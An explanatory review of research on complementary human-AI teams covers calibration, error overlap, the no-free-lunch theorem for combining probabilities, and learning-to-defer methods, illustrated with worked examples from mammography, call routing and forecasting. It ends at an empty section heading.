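# Complementary human-AI teams: when an AI should defer to people, and what games such as Hanabi show about working together

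## Dividing a task between a person and a machine

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that share a task. For example, a doctor and an image-reading program may examine the same scan, or a telephone system may handle the easy calls and leave the rest to a receptionist. Researchers have studied such teams since at least the 2000s, under names such as complementary computing, hybrid intelligence and human-AI teaming. Most of these researchers hope for complementarity, which means that the team does better than either member would alone.

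Breast screening is a current example. In Britain, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), although fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer. In November 2026, the universities of Cambridge and Warwick began a trial called EDITH to test whether AI can do some of this reading. The researchers expect nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites to take part, according to the Xinhua article *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). At least one radiologist will still read each image during the trial. If the results are good, some images may later need only one radiologist.

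Suppose an engineer has to build the program for such a service. The program will work beside a radiologist, and the patient needs the pair to find the cancer. The program that is most accurate on its own may not be the best one for this. In an invented example, a radiologist misses ten out of 100 cancers. Program A misses six, all of them among the radiologist's ten, while program B misses twelve, none of them among her ten. A is the better reader on its own, but she and A would both miss the same six cancers. She and B could catch all 100, but only if somebody or something can tell which of the two to believe on each scan, which is most of the difficulty.

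An engineer can build a machine to be as accurate as possible alone or as useful as possible to the particular person it works with. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) observed in *Learning to Complement Humans* that engineers had so far pursued accuracy in isolation. A machine can also be useful by saving labour, which is one aim of the EDITH trial. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

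### Who has the last word

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace the great majority of human-AI teams to three basic arrangements: assistance, combination and delegation.

Under assistance, the person looks at the machine's output and then decides. A radiologist may check the regions that a vision program has marked on a mammogram, or someone may talk a problem over with a chatbot. This is by far the most common arrangement. Because the person can ignore the machine, the result depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad.

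Under combination, the person and the machine both answer, and a formula or a further model merges the two answers. Astronomers have found supernovae in this way, by merging the classifications of volunteers with those of a neural network. One method, which Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers proposed in 2021, needs only the machine's probabilities and a record of the person's past answers. Say the program gives a scan a 30% chance of showing cancer. The radiologist says "cancer". According to her record, she says this for 80% of the scans that do show cancer and for 10% of those that do not. Bayes' rule then gives

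(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.77,

and the team reports cancer with a probability of 77%. The formula has the last word here, and it can outvote either member.

The calculation assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the person's answer is independent of the machine's output. This is doubtful when both look at the same picture, and the formula then counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the merged probability can be wrong even when the machine's own probabilities are perfect. The method works better when the person knows something that the machine does not, such as the patient's history. In *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, Nagar and Malone note that statistical models almost always predict more accurately than human experts, but that people are better at gathering data and noticing unusual circumstances.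 They combined forecasts from people and AI programs through a prediction market, in which participants trade on outcomes, and found the combined forecasts more robust than those of either group alone.

Under delegation, each case goes to either the person or the machine, and whichever receives it makes the final decision. Online platforms often moderate content this way, with a model removing plainly prohibited posts and leaving ambiguous ones to a human moderator. Researchers call it deferral when the machine passes a case to a person, and they call the part of the system that decides who answers the rejector. The rejector's choices matter a good deal because the person can correct only the cases that reach her.

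*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses studies of how AI and radiologists could share the reading of mammograms. Using 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme, Moshina and colleagues considered having an AI model read each examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70%, but it would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. These figures come from past examinations that radiologists had read under the existing routine, and radiologists may well read differently if they know that AI has already flagged every scan they see. A French study reversed the order, using AI as a safety net for mammograms classified as normal or benign.

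### Some terms from machine learning

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Most classifiers give a probability for each label. Engineers train a classifier on examples whose answers they know. A training loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the right answer, and training adjusts the program's internal settings, called parameters, to reduce the average loss. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Engineers can also weight the loss so that a missed cancer adds more to it than a false alarm.

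Training optimizes a classifier only for what its loss measures. An ordinary loss does not take the radiologist into account, so the classifier gets the same credit for detecting a cancer that she would have spotted anyway as for one that she would have missed. Whether training favors accuracy alone or usefulness to a person therefore depends largely on the loss.

The classifier's confidence is the probability that it gives to its preferred label. Calibration is the agreement between this stated confidence and how often the answer is right:

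- Take 100 scans on which a classifier states 80% confidence. If about 80 of its answers are right, it is well calibrated at that level.
- If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

Calibration differs from accuracy. If 1% of all mammograms showed cancer, a program that gave every mammogram a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the stated probability must equal the average rate at which the label is correct. If all scans are in one group, the program that always gives 1% passes. Finer groups make the test harder. If every distinct scan forms its own group, only a program that gives the true probability for each scan can pass.

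Teams depend on calibration because a person or a formula has to weigh the machine's answer against the human's. Suppose a rejector assigns a case to the classifier whenever the classifier's confidence is higher than the radiologist's usual accuracy. On one kind of scan, the radiologist is right 85% of the time. The classifier's confidence on these scans is 95%, but it is right on only 70% of them. The rejector will assign all of them to the classifier, and the team will do worse than the radiologist would have done alone.

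### Callers and galaxies

The idea of computing when to bring in a person predates today's neural networks. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) worked on it at Microsoft, where an automated system called VoiceDialer answered internal calls for directory assistance. It had to recognise one name out of more than 20,000. In a log of about 60,000 calls, it connected the caller to the right person 45% of the time. In another 25%, the caller pressed a key to ask for an operator, and in 13% the caller hung up. The rest went to an operator because the system had made too many mistakes or concluded that the name was not in the directory.

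Horvitz and Paek used the term "complementary-computing" for methods with an explicit policy about when and how to engage people. They trained models on the call log to predict how a call would end and how long that would take, using clues such as the speech recogniser's confidence scores. At each step of a call, their policy transferred the caller to an operator if the expected time with the automated system, including a possible wait for an operator at the end, was longer than the current wait for an operator.

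In a made-up call, the models give the system a 50% chance of succeeding after another 20 seconds and a 50% chance of failing after another 40 seconds, after which the caller must still queue for an operator. If the queue is 30 seconds, staying with the machine takes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (40 + 30) = 45 seconds on average, which is longer than queuing now, so the caller should go to an operator at once. If the queue is 90 seconds, staying takes 75 seconds on average, so the caller should stay. Whether the machine should hand over depends on how busy the operators are as well as how well the machine is doing.

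When Horvitz and Paek replayed logged calls under this policy, the calls became shorter on average at all three assumed waiting times (20, 40 and 60 seconds). But this was a simulation with no live callers, and it ignored how each transfer lengthens the queue for everyone else. It also assumed that operators, though scarce, always give correct help immediately, which makes the problem a good deal easier than the radiologist's.

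Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, dealt with people who do make mistakes. Their data came from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of galaxies as elliptical, spiral and so on. A typical galaxy had 44 votes, and machine vision had extracted 453 features from each galaxy's image. They trained one model to predict the final answer from the features and the votes so far, and another to predict the next vote. A planning program then simulated many possible runs of further votes and requested another vote only if the expected gain in accuracy was worth the cost.

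The program had to look far ahead because, for some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed its answer. A planner that considered only the next few votes would not have asked for any. On a test set of 1,000 galaxies, the best version reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as with all of them. When Kamar and colleagues set a high price on each vote, however, none of their planning methods did better than asking for no votes. The accuracy measure was also somewhat circular, because the "correct" class was the one on which at least 80% of the volunteers had agreed, although experts agree with such verdicts more than 90% of the time.

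Both projects improved the decision about when to consult a person, but neither retrained the underlying speech recogniser or vision software to be good at what people are bad at. As Wilder and colleagues point out, the predictive models in this earlier work were still designed to perform as well as possible on their own.

The galaxy study also illustrates the terms used for machines that act over many steps. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. That situation is called the state. In the galaxy problem, the state consists of the image features and all the votes so far, and the possible actions are to ask for another vote or to stop and answer. The reward is a number that measures how good the result is, in this case one dollar for a correct answer minus the cost of the votes. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every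 state. Kamar and colleagues worked out their policy by planning with their models' predictions. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead finds a policy through trial and error, acting many times and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward.

### Why researchers use games

These studies used records of callers and volunteers, so they could not show how people adapt to the machines they work with. A caller might, for example, become impatient with a new policy or learn to press zero as soon as the machine answers. To study such adaptation, researchers need people and machines to act together, preferably many times and under the same conditions.

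It is hard to study how people and machines work together in a hospital, because patients differ, the workload changes from hour to hour, and a missed cancer may come to light only years later. In a game, the rules fix the goal and every round ends with a score. The experimenter also chooses the partner, who may be a copy of the agent, an agent from another laboratory or a human stranger, and can deal the same cards to fifty different pairs to isolate the partner's effect. Games also suit reinforcement learning, because the score can serve as the reward and an agent can play millions of rounds at computer speed.

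Research on teamwork requires a cooperative game, in which the players win or lose together. Researchers have most often used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can help one another only through a limited supply of hints. A hint is useful only if the partner interprets it correctly, so an agent that plays superbly with copies of itself may baffle a person. But a game leaves out some of what a radiologist brings to the work, such as the fear of missing a cancer and knowledge about the patient that is not in the image.

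## When a team can do better than either of its members

Complementarity has an exact definition. Take one set of cases and measure the average loss of the person alone, of the machine alone and of the team. The team achieves complementarity if

L(team) < min(L(person), L(machine)),

that is, if its loss is strictly smaller than that of its better member. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. Other researchers call the same property synergy.

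Complementarity is easy to confuse with weaker claims. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, a program reads 90 correctly, and the radiologist with the program's advice reads 86 correctly. The team beats the radiologist alone, but the program alone would have read four more scans correctly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that in earlier studies where an AI's explanations made teams more accurate, the AI alone was better than both the person and the best team. Calling an AI helpful is an even weaker claim, because it may save the radiologist half her time while the team makes as many mistakes as she did before.

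Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the definition also leaves out a lot. It only compares the team with its members, so a person who gets 55 cases right and a machine that gets 52 achieve complementarity if they get 60 right together, even if 60 is a poor score. It ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort required. A team can also meet the definition on average while doing worse for a group of patients. And because the calculation needs the correct answers, a radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to believe the program about the scan in front of her.

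### The overlap of errors

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 cases right and a machine gets 85. A perfect referee, who picks the right answer whenever either member has it, would fail only where both are wrong. If both are wrong on five cases, the team gets 95 right. If the machine's 15 errors all fall among the person's 20, the team gets 85, the same as the machine alone, because the person is never right where the machine is wrong.

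The ceiling is therefore 100 minus the number of shared errors. The members' accuracies limit that number but do not determine it, which is why the less accurate of the two mammogram programs in the earlier example could be the better partner.

A common measure of the overlap is the error correlation, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* Write down a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer, once for the person and once for the machine, and correlate the two lists. If the person errs at rate p, the machine at rate m, and both err on a share s of the cases, the correlation is

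ρ = (s − pm) / √(p(1 − p) · m(1 − m)).

It is zero when the errors are independent and rises as they coincide. In the example, p is 0.20 and m is 0.15, which gives the following ceilings:

| Shared errors | Error correlation | Ceiling for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 97 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 95 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 85 |

Real referees make mistakes. In the row with five shared errors, both members are right on 70 cases, only the machine is right on 15, and only the person is right on 10. If every case is a yes-or-no question, they disagree on 25 cases. Always siding with the machine gets 15 of these right, so the referee has to choose correctly on at least 16 to beat it. Tossing a coin would give the team 82.5 correct answers on average, fewer than the 85 the machine gets alone. On the five shared errors, both members give the same wrong answer, so the referee has no sign of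 a mistake.

The referee also needs some clue about who is right. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi studied this in 2022 by comparing the two members' average losses on different kinds of cases. According to the summary in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), complementarity is impossible in their framework if each member's loss does not vary between kinds of case, or if one member does at least as well as the other on all of them.

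Guo and colleagues argue that there is also a threshold for the error correlation, above which no rule based on the two answers and the stated confidences can achieve complementarity, because both members are mostly guessing when they disagree. This is plausible, but the threshold is hard to use. They only sketch the proof, and their simple formula holds only for members who are barely better than chance. For two members who are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach, while their explanation in words gives 0.8.

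### Unequal information and unequal ability

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and machine errors to unequal information and unequal ability. A radiologist may know a patient's history that the AI lacks, while a driving-assistance system may use laser measurements that the driver never sees. Ability is unequal when both have the same information but process it differently. A program may detect tiny variations in an image, while a person can learn a task from a few examples and knows a lot about how the world works.

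They also divide the possible gain into two parts. In the example with five shared errors, the machine gets 15 cases wrong. The team can correct ten of these by adopting the person's answer. The other five need an answer that neither member gave, which the two can sometimes reach by exchanging what they know. For example, a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer might together correctly diagnose a benign one. The ceiling of 95 therefore applies only to teams that must pick one of the two original answers.

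Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate online experiment. In both experiments, participants first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then gave the team's final answer.

In the first experiment, some participants had information that the AI lacked. All the participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, and the listing price counted as correct. The AI had learned from a set of 15,474 houses, using the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. It gave each participant a price and a range of uncertainty. Of the 101 participants in the analysis, 48 also saw a photograph of each house. The other 53 and the AI saw no photographs.

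The second experiment varied the AI's abilities. Participants sorted 15 images, distorted with visual noise, into 16 classes such as airplane, dog and car. One group of 76 worked with an ordinary image classifier, and another of 68 worked with one that had also been trained on people's answers to do well on images that people find hard (a form of joint training). Participants saw the AI's answer but not its confidence.

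| Condition | Average error of person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses without photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| Houses with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |
| Images, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Images, AI trained around people | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The team had a lower average error than either member in all four conditions, although the difference for houses without a photograph could easily be due to chance. The photograph gave participants more opportunities to improve on the AI, and they achieved 45% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% without it. Averaged over all the houses, participants with the photograph reduced the AI's error by $27,860 where they knew better, but their other changes to its estimates added back a net $12,789, leaving an overall reduction of $15,071.

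The image experiment shows the effect of overlap more directly. With the ordinary AI, the person and the AI were both wrong on 20.3% of the answers, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have cut the AI's error rate only from 26.7% to 20.3%. With the other AI, both were wrong on only 1.9%. Participants working with that AI achieved 89% of the gain available from picking their own answer over the AI's, compared with 58% with the ordinary AI. But they also rejected more of the AI's correct answers, which lost them about ten percentage points.

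The size of this gain depends a good deal on the choice of images. The researchers chose 15 images on which both AIs had the same error rate but failed on different ones. On the full test set, the AI trained around people made more errors than the other AI (33.75% against 26.66%). The experiment shows that people can exploit such differences when they exist, but not that this AI would be the better partner on ordinary images.

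### The no-free-lunch theorem

In these experiments the person acted as the referee, and an imperfect one. It might seem that a formula could do better, provided that both members state honestly how sure they are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no formula can guarantee this. Their theorem rests on the following premises:

- Every case has one of two labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and the score is the share of correct answers.
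- Each member states a calibrated probability of cancer for every case.
- Alone, each member answers "cancer" if its probability is above 50% and "no cancer" if it is below.
- A fixed rule turns the stated probabilities into the team's answer. It tosses no coins and has no other information about the case or about the members' past answers.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate member in any situation that fits these premises. This is a much lower bar than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule essentially follows the same member all the time. It may depart from this only when another member is completely certain, stating exactly 0% or 100%. (If the favoured member says exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer, but this makes no difference to accuracy.)

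Their proof shows how to build a trap for any other rule. Take the rule "believe whoever is more confident", and apply it to these 34 invented scans:

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | Program's probability of cancer | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cancer | 60% | 20% | no cancer |
| 2 | no cancer | 60% | 0% | no cancer |
| 12 | no cancer | 0% | 20% | no cancer |
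| 3 | cancer | 20% | 60% | no cancer |
| 2 | no cancer | 0% | 60% | no cancer |
| 12 | no cancer | 20% | 0% | no cancer |

The radiologist is calibrated. She gives five scans a 60% chance of cancer, and three of them show it. She gives fifteen a 20% chance, and three of those show it. She gives the other fourteen a 0% chance, and none shows it. The same is true of the program. Each alone gets 29 of the 34 scans right. The team gets only 28 right, because it misses all six cancers. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

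The rule fails because calibration describes each member separately. The program's 20% is correct on average over fifteen scans, but it is badly wrong for the three on which the radiologist says 60%. If a rule ever overrules a member when nobody is certain, Peng and colleagues can construct a group of cases in which it does worse than that member and no better than any other member. If it overrules every member at some point, they can combine one such group for each member, and the rule does worse than all of them. Overruling a member is safe only when another member is completely certain, not just 95% confident, because a calibrated member who says 0% or 100% is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe division of labour, in which one member decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes.

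The theorem rules out a guarantee, so a rule that fails on these 34 scans may still do well in most hospitals. It also covers only two-label problems scored by the number of correct answers. If the score is the squared error of the stated probability, averaging the members' probabilities is never worse than relying on the worst member. But the theorem's premises are close to a common arrangement, in which a person sees a program's probability and weighs it against her own judgement. Most experiments with such teams have not found complementarity. People's biases are one likely reason, but the theorem suggests that even an unbiased person would have trouble if she knew only how confident she and the program were.

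Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that make guarantees possible. One is knowing that the members err independently. Three independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict by majority vote about 90% of the time. But nobody can assume that a person and a program looking at the same scan err independently. The other is a record of the members' answers alongside the correct ones. Anyone with such a record for the 34 scans would notice that "60% and 20%" always means cancer, and could then get every scan right. Learning to defer relies on such records. But Nalisnick and colleagues point out that even with them, no system can fully learn when to trust a person who relies on information the system cannot observe.

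### When errors point in opposite directions

Such records are hard to collect when outcomes take a long time to observe. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but would need years to run them all. Byun and Wilder (2026) ask in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* what the scientist must know about the model to be sure of benefiting from it.

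In their basic setting, she forecasts a number and wants a small squared error. She knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how they relate to the model's. She does not know how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a way of using the model that beats her own best forecast under every possibility she considers realistic. They prove that there is one if two conditions hold:

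- The model's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth.
- Her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so that the model does not tend to be too high when she is too high.

She first removes from the model's forecast whatever she could have predicted from her own forecast. She then adds a small multiple of the remainder to her own. Under the two conditions, the remainder points towards the truth on average, so adding a small enough multiple of it reduces her expected error. Byun and Wilder extend the result to some forecasts whose errors are not normally distributed and to yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project.

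With positively correlated errors, a guarantee is still possible if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. (A covariance is a correlation that has not been rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.) If δ is 0.5 and noise makes up 40% of the variance in her forecasts, γ must be below 0.2. The more the errors overlap, the better the model or the worse the scientist has to be. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation. If she knew exactly how the model's forecasts related to the truth, by contrast, she could profit from any new information in them.

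This guarantee is weaker than the title suggests, because the team is only guaranteed to beat the person working alone, who may not be its better member. If the model is much more accurate than the scientist, she may still do better by adopting its forecasts outright.

Byun and Wilder then checked how human and AI errors are related in practice. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The AI forecasts came from OpenAI's GPT-5 for ForecastBench and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the survey experiments. Human and AI errors were positively correlated in both datasets, at 0.963 for ForecastBench and 0.216 for the survey experiments.

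The first figure needs some caution. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have an average squared error of at most 0.25, but the human forecasts scored 0.514 and GPT-5's scored 0.451. When Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to go against typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216. The questions or their scoring seem to have been unusual. The unpredictable part of a yes-or-no outcome also affects every forecaster's error, so two people who both say 50% make identical errors whatever happens.

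Byun and Wilder also tried to change the correlation through instructions, such as asking the model to predict and correct human errors or to reason differently from people. Across 12 combinations of instruction and task, the correlation turned negative only once, falling to −0.338 when they told GPT-5-mini to contradict typical forecasters of the survey experiments. Combining the forecasts then reduced the squared error to 0.00490, from 0.00524 for the best that the human forecasts could achieve alone. They conclude that developers may have to train models for complementary errors.

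A record of past errors on one subject may not help with another. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining the survey forecasts using studies on other topics, then applied it to studies of attitudes to immigration. Its squared error was 0.00294, about six times as large as when they fitted it using immigration studies. For studies of how the framing of an issue affects opinion, fitting the formula on other topics made almost no difference to the error.

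## When the machine should pass a case to a person

Suppose a clinic has kept a record of a dermatologist's past diagnoses along with the correct ones. An engineer can use this record to estimate which kinds of cases she tends to get right. A method called learning to defer uses such estimates to decide whether she or the model should answer each new case. The ideal rule is simple, but the numbers it uses are hard to obtain.

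### The rule for a single case

Count every mistake as a cost of 1, whoever makes it. If the model answers, it should choose the label with the highest probability, and its expected cost is 1 minus that probability. If the dermatologist answers, the expected cost is 1 minus her chance of being right on this case. As long as she has time for every case, the decision about one case does not affect the others, so the system keeps the total lowest by taking the cheaper option each time. It should defer when

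P(the person is right on this case) > the highest class probability.

The machine should pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average, as long as the two probabilities are known exactly.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to three possible diagnoses of a skin lesion, and the dermatologist diagnoses 70% of such lesions correctly. The model's top diagnosis has an estimated 45% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for hers, so the system should defer to her.

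Consulting her also takes time. Suppose the clinic gives each consultation a penalty of 0.2, counting a mistake as 1, so it would accept one extra mistake to save five consultations. The expected loss from asking her rises to 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is more than the model's 0.45, so the model should now answer. The system should defer only if the person's chance of being right, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the highest class probability. For this lesion, the model should answer once the penalty exceeds 0.15.

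A person can be right 70% of the time even when the model gives the most likely diagnosis a probability of only 55%. Suppose that 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 are the true frequencies of the three diagnoses among lesions that the model cannot distinguish from this one. Someone with only the model's information could do no better than name the most common diagnosis every time and be right in 55% of cases. The accuracy of any other way of answering is a weighted average of the three frequencies, so it cannot exceed 55%. As Nalisnick and colleagues note, a person can beat such an ideal model only with additional information, such as the patient's history. Real models are not ideal, so a person may also do better by reading the same picture more skilfully.

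### Deferring because the model is unsure

An older approach, called rejection learning, goes back to work by Chow in 1957. The model answers when its confidence is above a fixed threshold and otherwise abstains. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for a more general method that also takes account of the person who receives the case. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. If it varies, a threshold can send cases to the wrong place. Here are three invented kinds of case with a threshold of 0.60:

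| Model's highest probability | Person's chance of being right | Threshold rule | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.70 | person | person |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | person | model |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | model | person |

With 100 cases of each kind, the threshold rule gets 200 of the 300 right on average and the optimal rule gets 222. Madras and colleagues give a medical example of the middle row. A model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. In the bottom row, the model is confident and usually right, but the person is right even more often.

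### Learning the rule from past answers

To train a deferral system, an engineer needs the features of many past cases, the correct answers and the person's answers. Madras and colleagues trained a model with two outputs, a prediction and a decision to pass, by minimising the loss of the whole system:

system loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss,

where s is 1 if the model passes the case and 0 if it answers. The person's loss is a fixed number taken from the record. Passing a case that she got wrong therefore increases the system's loss, and training reduces it by changing either the model's prediction or the decision to pass.

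Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they simulated the human decision-makers. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. They made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers about defendants who were younger than average, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems were more accurate than both the judge and an ordinary classifier. These systems sent the judge more cases involving older defendants, about whom it was reliable, and fewer involving younger ones.

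This is complementarity, but the simulation gave the judge an unrealistic advantage. Madras and colleagues told the judge whether the defendant went on to commit a violent crime, information the model lacked. For defendants who did, this reveals the answer, and no real judge could know it in advance.

Ideally, training would minimise the number of mistakes directly, but a small change to a model's parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't show how to adjust them. Engineers therefore minimise a smoother substitute loss. Mozannar and Sontag looked for a substitute with a firmer guarantee, called consistency. Minimising a consistent loss leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

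They found one by treating "defer" as an extra class. With three diagnoses, the network has four outputs, which a function called softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss on one training case is

loss = −log p(correct label) − [person was right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the person's recorded answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When she was wrong, only the ordinary loss for the correct label remains. Training then raises p(correct label), which lowers p(defer) because the outputs share a fixed total. When she was right, training pushes both up, and they compete.

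Over many similar cases, the competition settles at a definite point. Call the person's chance of being right q. The average loss is lowest when each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + q, and p(defer) equals q / (1 + q). For the skin lesion, q is 0.70, so the four outputs are

0.55 / 1.7 ≈ 0.32, 0.30 / 1.7 ≈ 0.18, 0.15 / 1.7 ≈ 0.09, and 0.70 / 1.7 ≈ 0.41.

"Defer" has the largest output, so the case goes to the dermatologist. All the outputs have the same divisor, so choosing the largest is the same as comparing q with the highest class probability.

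An engineer could also train one model to diagnose and another to predict when the person is right, and then compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also gives the optimal rule. But a small model that tries to fit every case may fit none of them well. It could instead concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. Wilder and colleagues pursued this idea at about the same time as Mozannar and Sontag, who added a weight, α, to the first term of the loss on cases where the person was right. In 200 trials on artificial data with simple linear models, α = 0 made the team 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing separate confidences. With α = 1, the two methods did equally well. However, α = 0 lacks the guarantee of consistency, which holds only for α = 1.

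Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with recorded human answers. About fifty people had labelled each of 10,000 small photographs, and they simulated an average annotator by drawing from these labels. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The team reached 96.3%, with the model answering about half of the photographs and getting 99.2% of those right. Comparing separate confidences gave 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. The simulated annotator's answers came from many people, though, and people who see only the photographs that a model finds hard might tire or become more careful.

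A more accurate team can still be less fair. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier and a simulated moderator judged whether tweets were hateful or offensive. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets more often when they were in African-American English, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The moderator's gap was only 0.03. When a system divided the tweets between them by comparing their confidences, the gap grew to 0.449, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss did not reduce it significantly. To address this problem, Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates to the system loss, so that their model could pass fewer cases from a group to a person biased against that group.

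### When the estimate exceeds 100%

The rule needs only a comparison, but a clinic may also want the probability q that the dermatologist is right, which it needs to tell her how risky a case is or to change the cost of asking without retraining the system. In principle, Mozannar and Sontag's network provides q. If p(defer) = q / (1 + q), then q = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). For the lesion, 0.41 / 0.59 gives about 0.70, the correct value.

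The formula works only if p(defer) is at most one half, and nothing in the network enforces this. If the trained network gives a p(defer) of 0.60, the person's estimated chance of being right is 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 100% for 39.4% of the test images in a simulation. When they capped these at 100%, the estimates were still overconfident and differed from the person's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

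To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick replace the shared softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and one more that estimates whether the person will be right. Each classifier produces its own probability between 0 and 1, so the person's estimated accuracy can no longer exceed 100%. The average calibration error fell to 3.01 percentage points. They prove that the new loss is also consistent, and in their experiments it was about as accurate as the softmax version or better. However, the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so the system gives a usable probability only for its preferred label.

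### More people, fewer records and less time

These methods assume one person with a long record of past answers and enough time for every case the system sends. A hospital has many doctors, and new ones arrive without a record. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a single network to predict whether any expert in a group would be right on a case, given a few of that expert's past answers. They used the network to generate these predictions for thousands of cases each expert never saw, then trained a deferral system on them. The system needs only a handful of answers from a new expert to adjust its decisions.

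On sets of everyday images, Ramgolam and colleagues' system came close to the accuracy of one trained on complete records, with as few as 20 labelled examples per expert in the hardest setting. But their ten experts were simulated, and each was always right on some classes of image and always wrong on the rest. One example from each class would be enough to learn where such an expert is right. A radiologist's strengths are much less clear-cut, and 20 readings would be too few to learn much about them.

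When several fallible people are available, it may be worth asking more than one. In *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), each person has a price and a record of typical mistakes. Before asking anyone, the system predicts each person's answer from this record and the model's own probabilities. It then chooses an inexpensive group, asks only its members and merges their answers with the model's. Mallela and colleagues tested the method with real human labels for two sets of images, and report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods at a lower cost. But when the model is confidently wrong about an image, which is when help matters most, its predictions of people's answers are likely to be wrong too, so the system may choose the wrong people or too few.

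When a system may consult a person on at most a given share of cases, it should ask where doing so would reduce the expected loss most. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) derives this as the best rule. Suppose the dermatologist has time for 200 of 1,000 lesions, and the 200th most useful consultation would reduce the expected number of mistakes by 0.20. Consulting on the lesion from the earlier example would reduce it by only 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, so the model should keep that case. The limit has the same effect as a penalty of 0.20 expected mistakes for each consultation. However, it applies to the average share of cases over time, so unlike Horvitz and Paek's telephone policy, the rule does not react to a queue that builds up during a busy morning.

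### Asking for information instead of handing over

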